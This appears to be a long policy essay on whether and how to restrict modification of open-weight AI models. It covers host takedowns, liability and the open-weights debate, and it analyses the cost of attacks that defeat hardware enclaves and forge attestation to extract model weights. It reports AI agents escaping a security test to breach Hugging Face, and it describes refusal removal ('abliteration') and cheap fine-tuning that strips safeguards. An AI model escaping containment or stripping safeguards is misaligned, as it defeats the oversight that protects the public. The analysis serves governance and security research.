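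Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that not every AI safety law conflicts with the First Amendment, though it accepts that regulating weights could sometimes be unconstitutional. Given this uncertainty, Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system for weights. Since a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court has generally required censors to decide quickly and to go to court themselves to block a work. A licensing body for AI models could follow the same procedure, though judges would then need to assess evidence about dangerous capabilities at short notice.

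### What hosting sites have removed

Hosting sites sometimes act without a court order or a new law. In June 2022, Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model that the YouTube presenter Yannic Kilcher had fine-tuned on posts from 4chan's politics board. People had already downloaded it, and copies stayed available elsewhere. In 2019, the creator of DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, withdrew it. GitHub then deleted several copies, but others continued to circulate.

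Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, provides the best evidence of what a larger ban can do. Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models that imitate identifiable people, mostly hosted on Civitai and mostly depicting women. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Making one takes as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a good home computer.

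In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models of real people. The technology site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face by July. That is about a seventh of the Oxford total. Some of the others probably survived in private collections or on smaller sites, but the ban seems to have made these models harder for casual users to find.

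Even the original developer may be unable to remove a model from a hosting site. Runway deleted its copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other users soon offered the same weights there, which the licence allowed.

Hugging Face generally allows uncensored language models. Its rules forbid illegal content and some harmful content, but removing a model's refusals does not normally break those rules.

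### Whether hosts should be liable

A legislature could require hosts to do more. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects sites from most civil claims over what users post, with exceptions that include copyright and federal crimes. In the EU, a host can become liable if it knows about illegal content and does not act promptly. Neither rule does much to restrict abliterated models, because most of them are legal. To make hosts remove them, a legislature would first have to define which ones are unlawful.

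Supporters of liability for hosts can argue that a regulator can fine the few sites that matter, such as Hugging Face or GitHub, but cannot supervise a thousand anonymous makers. Most people who use uncensored models also care about convenience, so far fewer would probably use a model they could get only through BitTorrent. Hosts could start with little effort by searching for "abliterated", which thousands of makers put in their models' titles.

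They would stop doing so as soon as sites searched for the word. Hosts would then have to test models for harmful behaviour, and on a site with 2 million models, as in the earlier example, even a small error rate could affect more innocent makers than guilty ones. A host that faced large fines would probably remove anything doubtful, including models that security researchers use. It might also stop serving the country. Civitai blocked British users in July 2025 to avoid the cost of complying with the UK's Online Safety Act. Determined users could still turn to file-sharing networks or hosts in other countries, and researchers would lose the public listings they now use to count altered models.

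The case for liability is stronger for companies that run altered models for paying customers than for sites that host the files. *Responsibility follows control* argues that each rule should target whoever controls a particular decision, and it compares AI with drink-driving law, which sets limits for drivers and can also penalise bars that serve drunk customers. A file host loses control of each copy once someone downloads it. A company like Venice.ai or Abliteration chooses which models to run, takes payment and can cut off a customer, so a court could hold it responsible for serving someone it had good reason to suspect. Some customers would switch to running models at home, but few could afford the hardware that the largest models need.

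## The case for leaving modification free

Most people who want modification to stay free accept that some of it is dangerous. They argue that barriers would do more harm to defenders, small companies and poorer countries than to attackers.

The best-known statement of this view is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. The Chinese company Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports that more than 270 organisations had signed the letter by 3 August.

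The signatories argue that open weights let organisations build on advanced models without training their own, bring prices down and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse.

### Defence and research

On security, the signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need similarly capable models to detect attacks and rehearse their response. They had a good example in an incident earlier that month.

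Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a group of AI agents used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, then stole credentials and spread through its internal systems over a weekend. Stout's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recounts that the agents were OpenAI's and had escaped from an internal security test.

Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models. Their log of more than 17,000 events was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the credentials in the log left the company's systems.

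Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". In its own, more cautious account, Hugging Face says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advises defenders to choose and test a local model before they need it.

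The incident is good evidence for keeping a capable model on one's own machines, but weaker evidence for the freedom to modify it. Hugging Face does not mention modifying GLM-5.2, and an encrypted release would also have kept the data on site. If the local model had refused too, open weights would have had an advantage, because a customer can remove refusals from them but not from an encrypted model. A developer could give vetted security teams a version that refuses less, but they would have to arrange this before an attack.

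Small organisations may not be able to afford that kind of arrangement. Stout argues that a $200-a-month subscription to a leading closed model cannot protect billions of devices, and that local open models may be the only economical way to detect phishing or review logs at that scale.

The signatories also say that openness helps outsiders find flaws and develop safeguards. Research on tamper resistance supports this claim. TAR and DLR-Lock both modify published models, and other researchers exposed TAR's weaknesses by retraining models that it was supposed to protect. A developer could invite researchers to do such work on a closed model, but it would then decide who could look for flaws.

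### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days after the letter was published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post on the company's website. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, especially in biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon. He argued that defending a population takes years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to produce Covid-19 vaccines.

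Neither side offers measurements of whether attackers or defenders gain more, and the answer may differ between fields. Hugging Face closed the hole in its systems within days, but vaccinating a country takes longer. Even in cybersecurity, defenders do not always need open models. Security researchers told NPR that companies using the best closed models to find and fix flaws may still have an advantage over attackers using open ones.

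If the balance differs by field, a barrier limited to one field makes more sense than a general one. Filtering material on biological threats out of the training data, for example, would leave a security team free to alter the rest of the model.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Stopping American businesses from using them would not reduce misuse, he argued, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He proposed three other measures:

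- Mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.
- Tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, including action against smuggling.
- Action against the industrial-scale distillation of American models.

None of these would stop anyone from altering a model that had passed its tests, so the tests would have to cover altered versions too. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, so China would need to take part. He thinks its participation may be possible in testing for biological weapons risks, which threaten China as well.

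### Who decides what a model may do

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the abliteration program Heretic, opposes barriers to modification. He told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, that "will lock in power structure forever". He compares a model to a search engine, which people can use for good or bad purposes.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but objects that a handful of private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who can work on the most advanced systems. He rejects "openness at all costs" and wants a shared research effort with enough resources to compete. Foundation Capital, an investment firm, adds in *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* that a world served by a few models would also concentrate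 decisions about what AI refuses to do.

The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic supports part of this argument, because a single letter cut off every customer of two models, including those officials had no concerns about.

However, being free to modify a model gives people no say over the next one. Under China's draft export controls, someone in India who adapts Chinese models could keep the current versions but might not receive their successors. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists the criteria for restricting models, which include training with 10^26 operations, having two trillion or more weights, and ranking in the world's top ten.

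Some scholars doubt that open weights do much to spread power. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, argue that open weights do less for democratisation and accountability than their supporters claim. According to Voss, a blogger, a 2024 paper in *Nature* found that companies often use the language of openness in ways that concentrate power among a few large firms. People who receive only the weights can run and alter a model, but cannot rebuild it without the training data and code. The largest models also need expensive hardware, so in practice mainly wealthy organisations can alter them.

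Many of the people making these arguments have money at stake. Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that NVIDIA benefits when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models. The letter's signatories also include investors, cloud companies and Venice, which sells access to uncensored models.

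Anthropic has the opposite interest, because it sells closed models. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open source competition" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). PPC Land's summary of an earlier Axios report cites an unnamed source who said leading AI companies or their allies had proposed a ban to the administration every three to five months. Amodei concedes that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but says this has never been his aim.

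Commercial interest does not fully predict what a company says. Google and OpenAI compete with Anthropic in closed models, yet both signed the letter after first abstaining. OpenAI's support may not be very strong. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made clear to journalists the day before the letter appeared that he did not support a ban, but he did not say so directly.

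### Languages, medicine and security work

Most fine-tuning adapts a model to a task its developer did not plan for. Hedlin (2026) explains in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that companies and researchers want to train models for specific tasks while keeping private data on systems they control.

Jacaranda Health, a non-profit in Kenya, adapted Meta's Llama to Swahili so that it could answer questions from pregnant women and new mothers. Such work may need more than an adapter, because a model built mainly for English breaks Swahili words into many fragments, which makes it slower and less accurate. Developers therefore often add new tokens and train the weights for them. A program for approved fine-tuning inside an enclave would have to allow such changes.

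In medicine, researchers at the Swiss university EPFL and their partners built Meditron by training the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on about 48 billion tokens, mostly medical papers and guidelines. By the formula given earlier, this took:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (4.8 × 10^10) ≈ 2 × 10^22 operations

That is about 14,000 hours on the chip in the earlier examples, and would cost about $42,000. If Llama 2 had carried a lock like DLR-Lock, and the increases measured on the two small Qwen models held at this size, the cost would have risen to between $270,000 and $8 million. By the earlier estimates, an attacker could remove the lock from a slightly smaller model for between $1,300 and $110,000. A general lock could therefore add more to the costs of a medical team that left it in place than to those of an attacker who removed it.

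Supporters of encrypted releases and key-based locks can reply that a hospital only has to ask for permission. That is reasonable for medical records or Swahili, because a developer has no reason to refuse and may have something to sell. Permission is harder to get when the customer wants the model to do what the developer trained it not to do. Noam Schwartz, who runs the security company Alice, told NPR that models without safeguards are useful for cybersecurity research and for catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre in Nebraska, said police might use such a model to simulate possible attacks. A developer would have to vet each customer and accept some blame if it chose badly.

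The difficulty of telling good uses from bad is also an argument for barriers. The International AI Safety Report, which NPR quotes, warns that features useful in medicine or research can be repurposed for harm, and that legitimate use can be hard to separate from malicious use once the weights are public. A developer that checks customers before giving them access can at least turn some away.

### Hardware that obeys its maker

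The objection to enclaves is older than language models. In 2002, when Microsoft and chip companies were planning "trusted computing" for home PCs, the free-software campaigner Richard Stallman called it "treacherous computing". He warned that computers would obey the companies that made them instead of the people who bought them. Film and software companies could use the technology to decide which programs opened a file.

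In 2003, Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed a compromise called "owner override", which would let owners choose what a chip reported to outsiders about its software. He had no objection to the chip reporting to its owner, but he objected to reports to outsiders that the owner could not control.

An owner override, which would let a computer's owner falsify the chip's report of what software is running, would make an encrypted release impossible. A hospital could run a program that saved the weights to disk while its chip reported the approved one, and the developer's server would send the key. Remote attestation is useful to the developer because the owner cannot falsify that report.

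Still, an enclave leaves the owner a good deal of freedom. The hospital agrees to run one sealed program and can run anything else on the same machine, including an altered open model. The objection is much stronger against chips that cannot train models without a licence, because those would restrict everything the owner does. If someone else can change the rules after the sale, a buyer cannot know what the restrictions will be.

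### Governing chips instead of files

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, opposes restricting access to open models but wants them to be governed.

His case against restriction starts with who owns the computers. He cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, with GPUs on offer in 30 of them. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance, and China about 15%. Most countries cannot train an advanced model, so they can either download one and adapt it or send their data to a foreign company.

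Gomes argues that restrictions would push people towards smuggled chips, unofficial tools and foreign providers, where nobody can monitor what they do. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips, and a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools. These examples make such a shift plausible, but they don't show how people would respond to limits on open weights, because they concern chip controls and workplace rules.

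He also argues that closing the weights would not solve the fine-tuning problem. Researchers removed the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's service, for less than $0.20.

Gomes would put the safeguards in the hardware, starting with three rules:

1. Chips would produce a signed record of every training run above a certain size.
2. The most capable models would run only on approved hardware that prevents unauthorised copying.
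3. Chips would report regularly to an oversight body and lose some of their abilities if they did not.

An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the system. Gomes cites warnings that governments could use such controls to shut down computing they found inconvenient, and that even allies might avoid chips with a remote off-switch. He therefore proposes that several parties approve any enforcement action, that their actions be logged publicly, and that the rules expire unless renewed.

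The first rule has the same weakness Gomes criticises in the EU's AI Act, since a size limit would miss the small modifications that remove a model's safeguards. The second rule would stop people from altering the most capable models on their own machines, so those models would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense. His plan would also take years to have much effect, since existing chips would keep working without the new controls.

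### Objections to bans alone

The arguments about defence, ordinary adaptation and concentrated power are objections to any barrier that lets a developer or an official decide what others may change. They are weak objections to signatures and origin tests, because these leave people free to alter a model. They would become stronger if hosts started refusing all unsigned models.

Other common objections apply only to blanket bans. Brookings argues that banning Chinese models would provoke retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate. Stout expects a ban to give a few American companies a legally protected market. Hedlin warns that if the United States abandoned open models, Chinese ones would spread with fewer safeguards. A developer could encrypt its own next model without causing any of these problems.

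Several opponents of bans accept conditions on release. Özcan and colleagues would make the degree of openness depend on a rigorous risk assessment. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes protecting developers from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, the developers would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each passes an independent evaluation. Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety.

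A writer for Tech Policy Press also disputes the claim that a ban would stop only people who obey the law. The writer compares it to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, and says gun bans have improved public safety in many countries. People who wanted a forbidden model would have to download it from a site like Hugging Face or run it on rented servers, the writer argues, and American law can reach both kinds of company. This argument is more convincing for a model that needs a rack of servers than for one that fits on a laptop and that people can share on a memory stick.

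## Does hardware protection hold when the attacker owns the machine?

An encrypted release prevents fine-tuning only while the weights stay inside the enclave. Chipmakers designed server enclaves mainly for cloud customers who want to protect their data from the cloud company's software. A developer that ships an encrypted model has a harder problem, because the customer it wants to restrict owns the machine, can open the case and has plenty of time.

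*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD's design assumes the host's software is hostile but that the host will not physically attack the running hardware. When a hospital runs an encrypted model on its own servers, the hospital is the host, so the developer has to trust it not to mount a physical attack, which the enclave cannot prevent.

### Three attacks from 2025

In autumn 2025, university researchers disclosed three attacks on server enclaves. Each used a small device placed between a server's memory and its motherboard.

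| Attack | Memory type | Products | Equipment cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | Forged attestation |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Forged Intel attestation; keys taken from an AMD enclave |

The low cost was the main surprise. Chuang, Seto and colleagues write in *TEE.fail* that earlier research had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000, and they conclude that hobbyists can now afford it. The attacks are also quick. A developer at the blockchain company Ritual puts WireTap at under 45 minutes and TEE.fail at about 15 in the essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute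 attack that also requires control of the operating system, which a machine's owner already has.

The attacks all exploit the way current server enclaves encrypt memory. The same data stored in the same place always looks the same once encrypted, so an observer can learn from the repetition without breaking the cipher. Intel's older enclaves for PCs did not have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel accepted the weaker method to protect up to a terabyte, and a large AI model would need nearly that much.

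### What a forged attestation gets the attacker

Under an encrypted release, the developer's server sends the decryption key to any machine that proves it is running the approved program. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that signs this proof from an Intel machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They could then sign false proofs for software running without protection. A customer who did the same could receive the model's decryption key in an ordinary program and save the weights to disk, without breaking into the enclave that runs the model. The customer could extract the signing key from a different machine, unless the server accepted only particular chips.

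The researchers passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI software unprotected, without breaking the GPUs themselves. They did this by combining a forged Intel statement with a genuine NVIDIA statement borrowed from another computer. In the usual arrangement, the processor's enclave decrypts the weights before passing them to the GPU, so a forged processor statement may be all the attacker needs. A design in which the GPU obtains the key directly should be harder to attack this way, because the GPU's memory is in the same package as its processor, but none of the three attacks tested that design.

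Better protection for the signing key would not be enough. Chuang and colleagues also took a private key directly from an enclave used by Secret Network, a blockchain system. With it they could obtain a master key shared by every machine in the network. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine, even though AMD had added a feature to hide encrypted memory from the host's software.

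None of these teams extracted a large language model. But the blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that recovered model weights by observing encrypted memory. An attacker who has the decryption key could use a simpler method.

### The chipmakers' replies

Intel confirms in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the attack extends to its 4th and 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix, for the same reason. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD had also declined to fix the weakness behind Battering RAM.

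Excluding these attacks is reasonable for cloud customers, whose machines sit in guarded buildings. Asad and colleagues say the attacks confirm that AMD was right to exclude them. But for a developer who ships models to customers, the exclusion means the hardware isn't designed to stop the most obvious attacker, a customer who owns the machine.

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change the memory encryption in existing chips. In September 2026, Sakurai still considered it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix (*TEE Anchor*). Servers now in use will probably stay vulnerable until their owners replace them.

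AMD has sometimes gone further than its stated policy requires. After BadRAM, a 2024 attack in which memory modules misreported their size, AMD added a check that runs when the server starts. In December 2025, it released firmware to counter a different physical attack, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. The start-up check does not stop Battering RAM, because its device behaves normally until the attacker switches it on later, as its inventors told The Hacker News (2025).

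Some owners may not have to open the case. Tom's Hardware describes a 2026 attack called Fabricked, in which a malicious host alters the motherboard's firmware to read protected memory and forge attestation reports. AMD has issued or scheduled fixes for the affected chips. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind attestation from AMD's older EPYC Milan chips. An owner with this secret could probably sign a false statement that the chip had the latest firmware, so updates might not restore trust in it. A developer can refuse to send keys to Milan chips, but only after learning of the flaw.

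### The risk across many sites

A single leak could make the weights available to everyone, so the developer has to consider the chance that protection fails at one or more sites, not just the chance that it fails at a typical site.

If each of n sites has the same independent chance p of a successful extraction in a year, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is 0.1%. With 20 sites, the result is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. With 1,000 sites, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

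| Sites | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

These values of p are illustrative, since nobody has enough experience with encrypted releases to measure the real value. But the number of sites makes a large difference at any plausible value. To keep the total yearly risk below 1% with 1,000 sites, a developer would have to hold the yearly chance of a leak at each site to about one in 100,000. The risk also accumulates over time. With a yearly chance of 0.1% per site, the chance of a leak within five years is about 10% for 20 sites and 99% for 1,000 sites.

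Real sites are not equally secure, and an attacker can choose the weakest. If 19 sites each have a 0.1% yearly chance of a breach and one poorly secured site has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one breach is about 12%, most of it from the poorly secured site. Failures are also not independent, because sites often use the same chips. If a newly published attack raised the chance at every site from 0.1% to 5%, the yearly risk for 20 sites would rise from 2% to 64%.

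### Film discs and games consoles

Film studios and console makers have tried for decades to sell hardware that keeps secrets from its owner.

| Product | First sold | What happened | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVD | 1996 | Programmers released DeCSS in 1999 | About three years |
| Xbox | November 2001 | A researcher extracted a secret key in early 2002 | A few months |
| HD DVD | March 2006 | A user released a program for decrypting films in December 2006 | Nine months |
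| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | Hackers worked out Sony's signing keys around the end of 2010 | About four years |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | Researchers published a permanent flaw in April 2018 | About 13 months |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | No public method of running pirated games appeared for over a decade | More than ten years |

The first Xbox failed in much the same way as the server enclaves. Andrew Huang, then a student at MIT, recovered its key by reading the traffic between two chips. In 2022, a team that included several of the TEE.fail researchers showed how to extract film keys from PowerDVD, a player that relied on Intel's SGX enclaves to protect Ultra HD discs.

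HD DVD and Blu-ray were supposed to recover from such failures, because the industry could put new keys on later discs and shut out a compromised player. The industry did this after users published an important key in early 2007, but people had already extracted the replacement by the time the new discs reached shops that May. Even a secure key would not have locked the films that people had already copied. Nintendo likewise corrected the flaw in new Switch consoles but could not repair the ones it had sold.

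A developer would face the same limit. It could deliver its next model with new keys and better hardware, but the leaked model would keep working. The damage could also be more concentrated than in the film industry, because a single extraction could give away the developer's best model rather than one film from a catalogue of thousands.

The Xbox One is the strongest evidence that hardware protection can hold when the attacker owns the machine. Microsoft designed it on the assumption that its owner would attack the hardware, and the protection lasted longer than most AI models stay useful. Server enclaves could in principle do as well if chipmakers adopted the same goal. But servers may be harder to protect because they combine parts from several companies, whereas Microsoft controlled the whole console. A frontier model might also attract an intelligence service, a stronger attacker than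 the people who wanted free games on the Xbox.

### Making the owner's job harder

Supporters of encrypted releases can reply that a developer could release a valuable model to only a few chosen customers, control where the machines are kept and add protection around the chips.

The first step is to send keys only to listed machines. Attestation normally proves what a machine is running but not where it is. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement lets an owner sign a certificate for each processor, and AMD offers registered cloud companies something similar. Sakurai proposes a version that works with enclaves from Intel, AMD and Arm and adds only about five milliseconds to a check. The certificate names one chip, so a signing key stolen from another machine does not help the attacker. An owner can withdraw the certificate without waiting for the chipmaker.

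Sakurai assumes that attackers cannot touch the certified machines. If the customer is the attacker, the certificate proves only that the machine belongs to the customer. Ownership certificates work best when a cloud company keeps the machines and its customers have no physical access to them.

Guarded rooms also fail to stop an attacker who controls them. The Ritual developer describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical security. Someone would have to bring equipment past all of these, attach it to a live server and leave unnoticed. Flashbots, which develops blockchain software, pointed out that Chuang and colleagues had attacked a laboratory copy of its BuilderNet system, and that Flashbots restricts who may run the real one. A hospital's own guards would keep out thieves but would not stop the hospital's management. To guard against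 the management, the model's developer would have to lock the servers in a cage that its own staff controlled, or rent space for them in a third party's data centre.

A tamper-responding case erases its keys when someone opens or drills into it. Banks have used small devices of this kind for decades. In 2001, Cambridge researchers extracted keys from one of the best, IBM's 4758, through a software flaw, without having to defeat the case. Enclosing an AI server is harder because technicians need to replace failed parts and the server gives off far more heat; a rack of 72 GPUs draws more than 100 kilowatts. The developer would also have to accept that a false alarm could shut down a hospital's model.

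Revocable keys limit the damage when the developer notices a problem in time. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key server and, for particularly risky models, keeping the server offline except when an enclave needs to load the weights. They also advise against using the same key for too many copies, so that a stolen key would not open every customer's file. However, an attacker needs to open only one file to fine-tune the model.

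The developer can also plant a different set of fingerprints in each customer's copy, so that a leaked model can be traced to the customer it came from. A hospital or bank has a lot to lose from a lawsuit, so the risk of being sued may deter it more than the hardware does. Fingerprints are less useful against a burglar or a spy, because they identify the customer whose copy was stolen, not the thief.

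### Which attackers these measures stop

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels, each based on the attacker a developer could probably keep out. The last column below is an estimate based on the attacks already described and does not come from RAND.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources | What an encrypted release would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | An enclave that the attacker cannot physically reach |
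| SL2 | Lone professional | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Also a list of approved chips and prompt updates |
| SL3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million | Also an independently guarded room and a tamper-responding case |
| SL4 | Routine operation by a leading state agency | 100 experts, a year, $10 million | Also very few sites and hardware designed to resist physical attack |
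| SL5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion | More than any current product offers |

An owner is more dangerous than these budgets suggest, because the owner already has the access that a thief must pay for. The equipment for TEE.fail costs no more than the SL1 budget, although the attack takes more skill than most amateurs have. With SL2 resources, a capable professional working for the owner could probably defeat an unguarded enclave.

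According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND requires enclaves at SL4 and SL5 to resist physical attacks, generate and hold the encryption key themselves, and run only audited and signed code. Current server enclaves do not meet the first requirement, as Intel and AMD in effect acknowledge. At SL5, RAND also recommends a team of specialists to search for unknown flaws in the components that protect the weights. A developer could hire such a team but could not repair the memory encryption in its customers' chips.

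States may not need to attack the hardware. The Ritual developer argues in their essay that a government could secretly order a cloud company to help, and speculates that it could make Intel or AMD hand over signing keys. A developer that ships a model abroad therefore has to consider the customer's government as well as the customer.

### Where an encrypted release is justified

The evidence supports using enclaves in large, well-guarded data centres. A developer that rents cloud servers can use enclaves to keep its weights from the cloud company's software and most of the company's staff, and physical security makes the 2025 attacks difficult. A customer with strict privacy rules could use a model there without having access to the hardware, but this would not suit an organisation that must keep its data in its own building.

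Supplying a hardware-protected model to customers who need it on site is reasonable if there are only a few dozen of them, the developer has checked them, and a leak would be a commercial loss rather than a danger to the public. A hospital that wants to summarise records, for example, has little reason to risk its contract by extracting the weights. Google's plan to supply Gemini to governments, hospitals and banks could fit this description if Google limits the number of sites and does not rely on the enclave alone. The developer should still assume that the weights will leak eventually and test in advance what someone could do with them after fine-tuning.

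The evidence does not support selling encrypted copies of a frontier model to anyone with a suitable server, even if each machine passes attestation. If hundreds of unguarded sites held copies, someone would probably extract the model within a few years, and a shell company could order a server to do so. Encrypted releases for home computers would be even less secure, because the developer could not check the buyers or guard the machines.

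A developer should not ship a model that would be too dangerous to release openly if a single leak could cause a disaster. A company protecting its revenue might accept twenty careful sites with a 2% yearly risk of a leak. The same risk would be hard to justify for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and the developer would do better to keep that model on servers it controls.

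## How much delay do the barriers buy?

Even if nobody extracts a model from its enclave, another developer can publish an unprotected model that does the same things. A barrier on one model can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability but not prevent it. Casper and colleagues take a similar view of safeguards trained into open weights, which enough fine-tuning can always undo.

### The fastest route sets the delay

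An attacker who wants a capability that a protected model has can get it in four main ways:

- break the protection and alter the model
- wait for a rival developer to publish an equally capable model without protection
- distil the protected model, or a similar closed one, into a model of their own
- steal readable weights from the developer

If these take b, r, d and s months from the day of release, the barrier buys this much time compared with publishing the weights openly:

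delay = min(b, r, d, s)

Suppose breaking the protection takes 12 months, distillation takes 9, a rival's open model appears after 4, and nobody steals the weights. The barrier then delays unauthorised fine-tuning by 4 months. Hardware that takes 24 months to break would not lengthen that delay. Persuading the rival to keep its weights private would raise it to 9 months.

The protection only has to last until the rival appears, so it does not have to be perfect. Suppose the rival appears after four months, and there is a 10% chance each month that someone breaks the protection and publishes the weights. The average delay is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ ≈ 3.4 months, where each term is the chance that the protection is still intact at the start of that month. Perfect protection would give the full four months, which is less than three weeks longer.

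The barriers add no delay if the developer's model is no better than the best open one. They also add none if the developer would otherwise have kept the model on its own servers, because shipping an encrypted copy only gives attackers another way to get the model.

The length of the delay depends as much on a rival's decisions as on the barrier. In August 2026, Zhipu AI (Z.ai) gave GLM-5.3 to selected partners before publishing the weights. Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, quoted by Baptista and Chen, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai had published the weights by the end of September, so the wait added less than two months.

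The delay is hardest to estimate for theft. Meta's first LLaMA leaked after about a week, but a well-guarded model might never leak.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The open rival is the easiest route to measure. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten for most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The table adds figures from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a later analysis for Epoch.

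| Source | Open model | Type of test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General | 4, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 |

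(CAISI names the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched. The lags come from the release dates.)

Part of the disagreement comes from how the evaluators measure the lag. Epoch takes the best open model on a given day and finds the last day on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. CAISI counts from the release of the closed model that performs about as well as the open one. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it stayed at or near the top of Epoch's index until Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook it in November. An open model that matched GPT-5 in late April 2026 was therefore about eight months behind by CAISI's method and about five by Epoch's.

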